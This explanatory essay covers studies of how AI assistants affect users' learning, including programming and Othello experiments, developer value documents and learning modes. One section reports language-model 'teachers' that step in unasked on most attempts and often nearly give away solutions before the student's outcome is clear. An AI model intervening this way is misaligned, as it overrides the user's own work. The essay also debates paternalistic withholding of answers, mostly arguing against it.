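A hospital that plans unaided practice knows which decisions its doctors make and which skills they need to keep, but the company behind a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude doesn't know either of these things about its users. One person may use the same assistant for a recipe, a contract clause and a piece of code on the same day. Nobody schedules time for that person to practise without it or tests what they can still do alone, and they may not want to learn anything.

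Few users of AI assistants have to be ready to take over the way a pilot does, because if one assistant is down, another is usually available. More often, they need enough skill to judge what the assistant gives them. A programmer who will have to maintain the assistant's code needs to understand it, but someone who asked for a recipe mostly needs one that works.

These assistants respond only when asked, but many people now ask routinely. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, found that AI had replaced search engines, documentation and forums as the first place they looked for help. In 12 of 13 interviews, it had also replaced senior colleagues for questions about syntax, libraries and how to implement something. The juniors still asked seniors about project conventions, business rules and overall design. Most thought they were learning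 less deeply than they would through reading and trial and error.

Programmers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) likewise reported reading less documentation when they worked with AI. They said they were learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, but getting better at designing software and directing AI agents. They also reported spending less time breaking problems into parts, and nobody knows yet whether people who direct AI still need that skill. Both studies rely on programmers' self-reports, which are better evidence of habits than of skill.

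### What developers say their assistants should do

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a long description of the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want a lesson in how to write it. The situation changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for them.

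The default is therefore to give the answer, and other passages support this. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. They list paternalism, watering down a task without saying so, and asking more clarifying questions than a simple job needs as annoying behaviour. If Claude gives less help than it could, it has to be open about that. For example, it could first offer a hint to a user revising for an exam, but it couldn't present the hint as the best it can do.

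Asking whether users would endorse their reliance on reflection is a sensible test, but it is hard to apply. A junior programmer would probably endorse getting each piece of code from Claude, because each request saves time and gives up little learning. The same programmer might not endorse the result of a thousand such requests, which could be two years in the job without learning to debug. Askell and Carlsmith write about forms of reliance rather than single requests, so their test seems to cover long-term effects, but an assistant that sees only the current conversation has little evidence of those effects.

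OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, has changed its emphasis. The 2025 version aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool to their needs. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and OpenAI added default behaviours to support it.

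Autonomy and agency can conflict. An assistant that writes every essay a student requests respects the student's choices but does little for the student's ability to write. The new wording gives OpenAI a reason to care about that ability, though it may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Deciding whether to give a learner the answer is often difficult, and he also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases.

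### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when programmers use an ordinary AI assistant for a task that is new to them, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, but the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The 52 participants programmed in Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write first a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering how Trio works, what pieces of code do and what is wrong with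 faulty code.

In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz and those without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but still large. The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves, which probably taught them to recognise the same errors in the quiz. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The assistant group scored lower at every level of experience.

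In return, people with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gain was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The assistant did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with the assistant into six patterns of use:

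| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
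| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Weighted by group size, the average was about 69% for the first three groups, slightly above that of the people who had no AI, and about 33% for the last three. People who asked only about concepts were faster than every group except those who had the assistant write everything, so learning did not always take longer.

Participants fell into these patterns on their own, and the groups are tiny. A programmer who asks about concepts may be more curious or more capable to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the task. Shen and Tamkin had told participants to work as fast as they could for a flat fee, which probably encouraged some to hand the work to the assistant. The randomized comparison is solid evidence that an ordinary assistant reduced learning in that session. The table is a plausible guide to how people might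 avoid that loss, but confirming it would take an experiment that assigns people to the patterns.

### Thinking aloud and asking for the move

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of how people talk to an assistant and how well they later do without it. Participants, who were not skilled players, finished a game of Connect Four or Othello with an assistant's help, then played similar positions alone. The assistant was told the best next move and instructed to act as a coach, but it could give the move to anyone who asked.

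Among 111 people who played Othello with an AI assistant, those who asked for the next move more often did better while they had help (a correlation of 0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse afterwards (−0.22). Thinking aloud about a move, as in "I'm thinking c8", was unrelated to how well they played with help, but was associated with better play later (0.36). People who did well with the assistant tended to do slightly worse without it, so good results with help were a poor sign of learning.

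One player first demanded to know where to play, then sent "now?" four times in a row. The conversation lasted 68 seconds. The player narrowly won the aided game with 33 squares, then averaged 24 when playing alone, compared with 28.5 for the typical player.

These are correlations, and people who think aloud may pay more attention to the board. Controlling for some measures of skill taken before the assistant appeared did not change the correlations, but those measures barely predicted how well people played.

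Another 100 people played all the Othello positions without AI. They did much worse than the AI users on the first position (21.5 squares, compared with 27.3) and about the same on the later ones. Even people who often asked the AI for the move did not play significantly worse afterwards than people who had never had help. Only those who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages clearly differed from the group without AI, finishing 1.8 squares ahead.

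So the assistant did not reduce average learning here, unlike the one Shen and Tamkin's programmers used. One possible reason is that programmers notice a mistake as soon as their program crashes, while Othello players may not notice a weak move for several turns. If so, working alone is better practice for programmers than for Othello players, and the players lose less by using an assistant. The players with AI did overestimate themselves, though, rating their success in the later games at 2.95 out of 7, compared with 2.51 for the group without AI.

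How people worded their messages affected the help they got. Li and colleagues reworded real messages and gave them to four different models. The replies contained more direct answers when the messages asked for the next move, and more description of the board when they asked about the previous move. Players who thought aloud by naming a square and asking whether it was any good often got the best move in reply, while players who asked why something had happened, or what would follow from a move, rarely did. A user who wants to learn can therefore get better help from an ordinary assistant by asking "what happens if I play here?" instead of "should I play here?"

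### When assistants step in unasked

An assistant that waits to be asked at least gives people a chance to think first. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do when they can choose when to help. A small language model played a student and worked through 1,500 maths problems, faulty programs and brain teasers. A larger model played the teacher. It saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and decided after each piece whether to wait or send a message. It could send only one.

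Four teacher models stepped in on 90% of attempts, after seeing an average of 18% of the student's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Stepping in early was reasonable for brain teasers, since the student solved only 14% of them unaided, but less so for maths problems, since it solved 70% of those unaided.

For comparison, 25 people played the teacher on a set of 30 brain teasers under the same conditions:

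| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 94% | 74% |
| Average share of the reasoning they saw first | 24% | 74% |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded | 72% | 37% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 14% | 5% |
| Messages that almost gave the solution | 45% | 30% |

People sometimes just told the student that a line of thought was wrong or going well, which the models never did. When the models were shown the complete attempt and whether the answer was right, they intervened on fewer than 3% of the problems the student had solved. So they can leave a successful student alone when given the outcome, but without it they intervened before the outcome was clear. Telling them to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

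About a quarter of the interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5% did the opposite. The interventions did not reliably help the student with a similar new problem, but this is weak evidence about human learning because the student was a language model reading a record of the earlier attempt. The findings about timing are more informative, though companies have since released newer models.

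People increasingly use tools that don't need a specific question, such as code completion, which finishes a line as the programmer types, and agents, which carry out a whole job from one instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect both to reduce learning more than the chat assistant in their experiment did, because users no longer have to work out what to ask. In their recordings, people reread the instructions and rewrote their questions, and sometimes took up to six minutes on one question. Their prediction fits the result that people who handed over all the coding learned little, but the experiment did not test it.

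An assistant can take the initiative without taking over the work. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a user who asks Claude to fix one bug in a program. They say Claude should point out any other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them, because the user wants a working program but hasn't asked for other changes. The rule also happens to be good for the user's skills, because Claude checks the code in the background and the user decides what to do about each bug it finds.

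### Study and learning modes

Developers also offer separate modes for people who want to learn. ChatGPT has study mode, Gemini has guided learning and Claude has learning mode. Maier and colleagues describe all three as relying on guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning.

Suppose a pupil asks for help with 3x + 7 = 22. An ordinary assistant subtracts 7, divides by 3 and gives the answer, x = 5. In a learning mode, the assistant might ask what the pupil has tried, then ask how to get 3x alone on one side. If the pupil subtracts 7 from only one side, the assistant points to that step and lets the pupil correct it. It might then set a similar equation to check that the pupil can solve it without help.

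Anthropic has adapted the idea for working programmers in Claude Code, its programming agent. In explanatory mode, the agent writes the code and explains its choices. In learning mode, it also leaves some pieces for the programmer to write. Explanatory mode resembles how some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study used their assistant, asking it for explanations. Learning mode adds the practice those programmers missed by having the assistant write the code.

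The closest independent evidence on such modes is the Turkish school experiment, in which the chatbot that gave hints did no harm but produced no gain over a textbook. That chatbot had an answer key. A commercial mode has none when someone types in a new question, so it may guide a programmer with an unusual bug towards the wrong cause.

A fair test of a commercial mode would give some learners the mode, some the ordinary assistant and some neither, then compare their unaided work weeks later. It should include everyone offered the mode, even those who soon switched it off, because leaving them out would skew the results toward the most determined learners.

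### The case for and against withholding answers

The simplest argument for giving people answers is that they asked for them. An adult who wants a spreadsheet formula has usually decided, reasonably, that learning to write one isn't worth the time. An assistant that responds by asking what the formula's first step should be treats the person as a pupil. Assistants have more than a billion users, most of whom are not studying anything when they ask, so even a short lesson that few of them want would waste a lot of time.

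People also get around restrictions. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did after clearer warnings. The researchers then switched to a different group of participants and checked screen recordings. If people break the rules of a paid study to get AI's help, many will leave an assistant that withholds answers for one that doesn't, and those who stay may be the ones who needed the restriction least.

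However, people often can't see what they are losing. They notice the time saved right away but notice the lost skill only later, if at all, and people who have used AI tend to overrate how well they do without it. Liu and colleagues found that they may also give up sooner on unaided work. A choice is weaker evidence of what someone wants when they don't know what they are losing by making it.

Companies can't detect the problem from user satisfaction either. One of the Othello players asked about general principles and never requested a move. This player lost the game with the assistant badly, with 19 squares, then averaged 36 squares playing alone, which tied for the best score in the study. The player called the assistant "not helpful" because it kept suggesting things to think about instead of naming the best move and a strategy. A single case can't show that this behaviour helped, but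 a company that adjusts its assistant to please such users would remove the behaviour.

Much of the disagreement is about which of a person's wishes should count. A programmer with a deadline wants working code now, but in two years may wish they had learned to debug. Respecting only the first wish ignores something the programmer cares about, but acting on the second requires the assistant to guess what they will value later, including whether the skill will still be useful. For example, many programmers who would once have regretted not learning a library's syntax may now never need it.

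The objection to paternalism is weaker when other people depend on the skill. A trainee doctor may be happy to skip the effort of learning to diagnose, but future patients also have an interest in whether the doctor learns. That is a good reason for a hospital to restrict the help an assistant gives its trainees, but a poor reason for a developer to restrict the help everyone gets, because the developer can't tell which users are trainee doctors.

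Users can also keep learning after an assistant gives them a full answer. The two programmers who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code had the best scores in the experiment. Two people are very weak evidence, but an assistant could offer a follow-up question after the answer, and users who didn't want it could easily ignore it.

### Asking, inferring or offering a mode

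When a programmer types "write a function that reads these dates", the assistant could ask whether they want finished code or help writing it. This leaves the decision with the user and reaches people who would never have looked for a learning mode. But if the assistant asked on every request, the question would soon become a nuisance, and most people would probably choose the code without thinking. Asking once at the start of a project and remembering the reply would avoid most of the annoyance. The assistant would need to ask again occasionally, because someone who wants to learn at the start of a project may later have a deadline.

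The assistant could infer the user's goal instead of asking. Strong clues include a pasted homework sheet, a mention of an exam, or a fifth request for the same kind of code in a week. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's updated guidance covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. Inference takes no effort from the user when it works, but it will often be wrong if few people want to learn. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests come from people who do. If the assistant recognises 80 of them and mistakes 180 of the other 900 for learners, it gives hints to 260 people, most of whom just wanted the answer.

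That error rate would be intolerable if the assistant refused to give those 180 people the answer, but only mildly irritating if they could get it by saying they wanted it. The assistant could also give the answer and offer to help the user try the next one alone. An assistant that relies on inference should therefore be quick to drop its guess when the user objects, particularly when the guess is based only on how the question is worded.

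A learning mode avoids the guessing because the user chooses it. It also lets people decide before they are tempted, as many of the chess players with a tip button seemed to want. But people have to think of learning to use it. A junior programmer who is behind on a project is unlikely to turn the mode on, and can turn it off in a second if they do.

The three methods suit different people, so a developer could reasonably use all of them: full answers by default, a mode for skills the user has decided to build, and an occasional offer of help when someone's requests suggest they are stuck on the same thing. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, short notes on people's own requests led them to ask for fewer complete answers, which gives some support for the occasional offer. For people learning a job, the employer is better placed than the developer to decide. It knows which skills the work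 requires, and it can turn on a learning mode for trainees and give them the extra time it requires.
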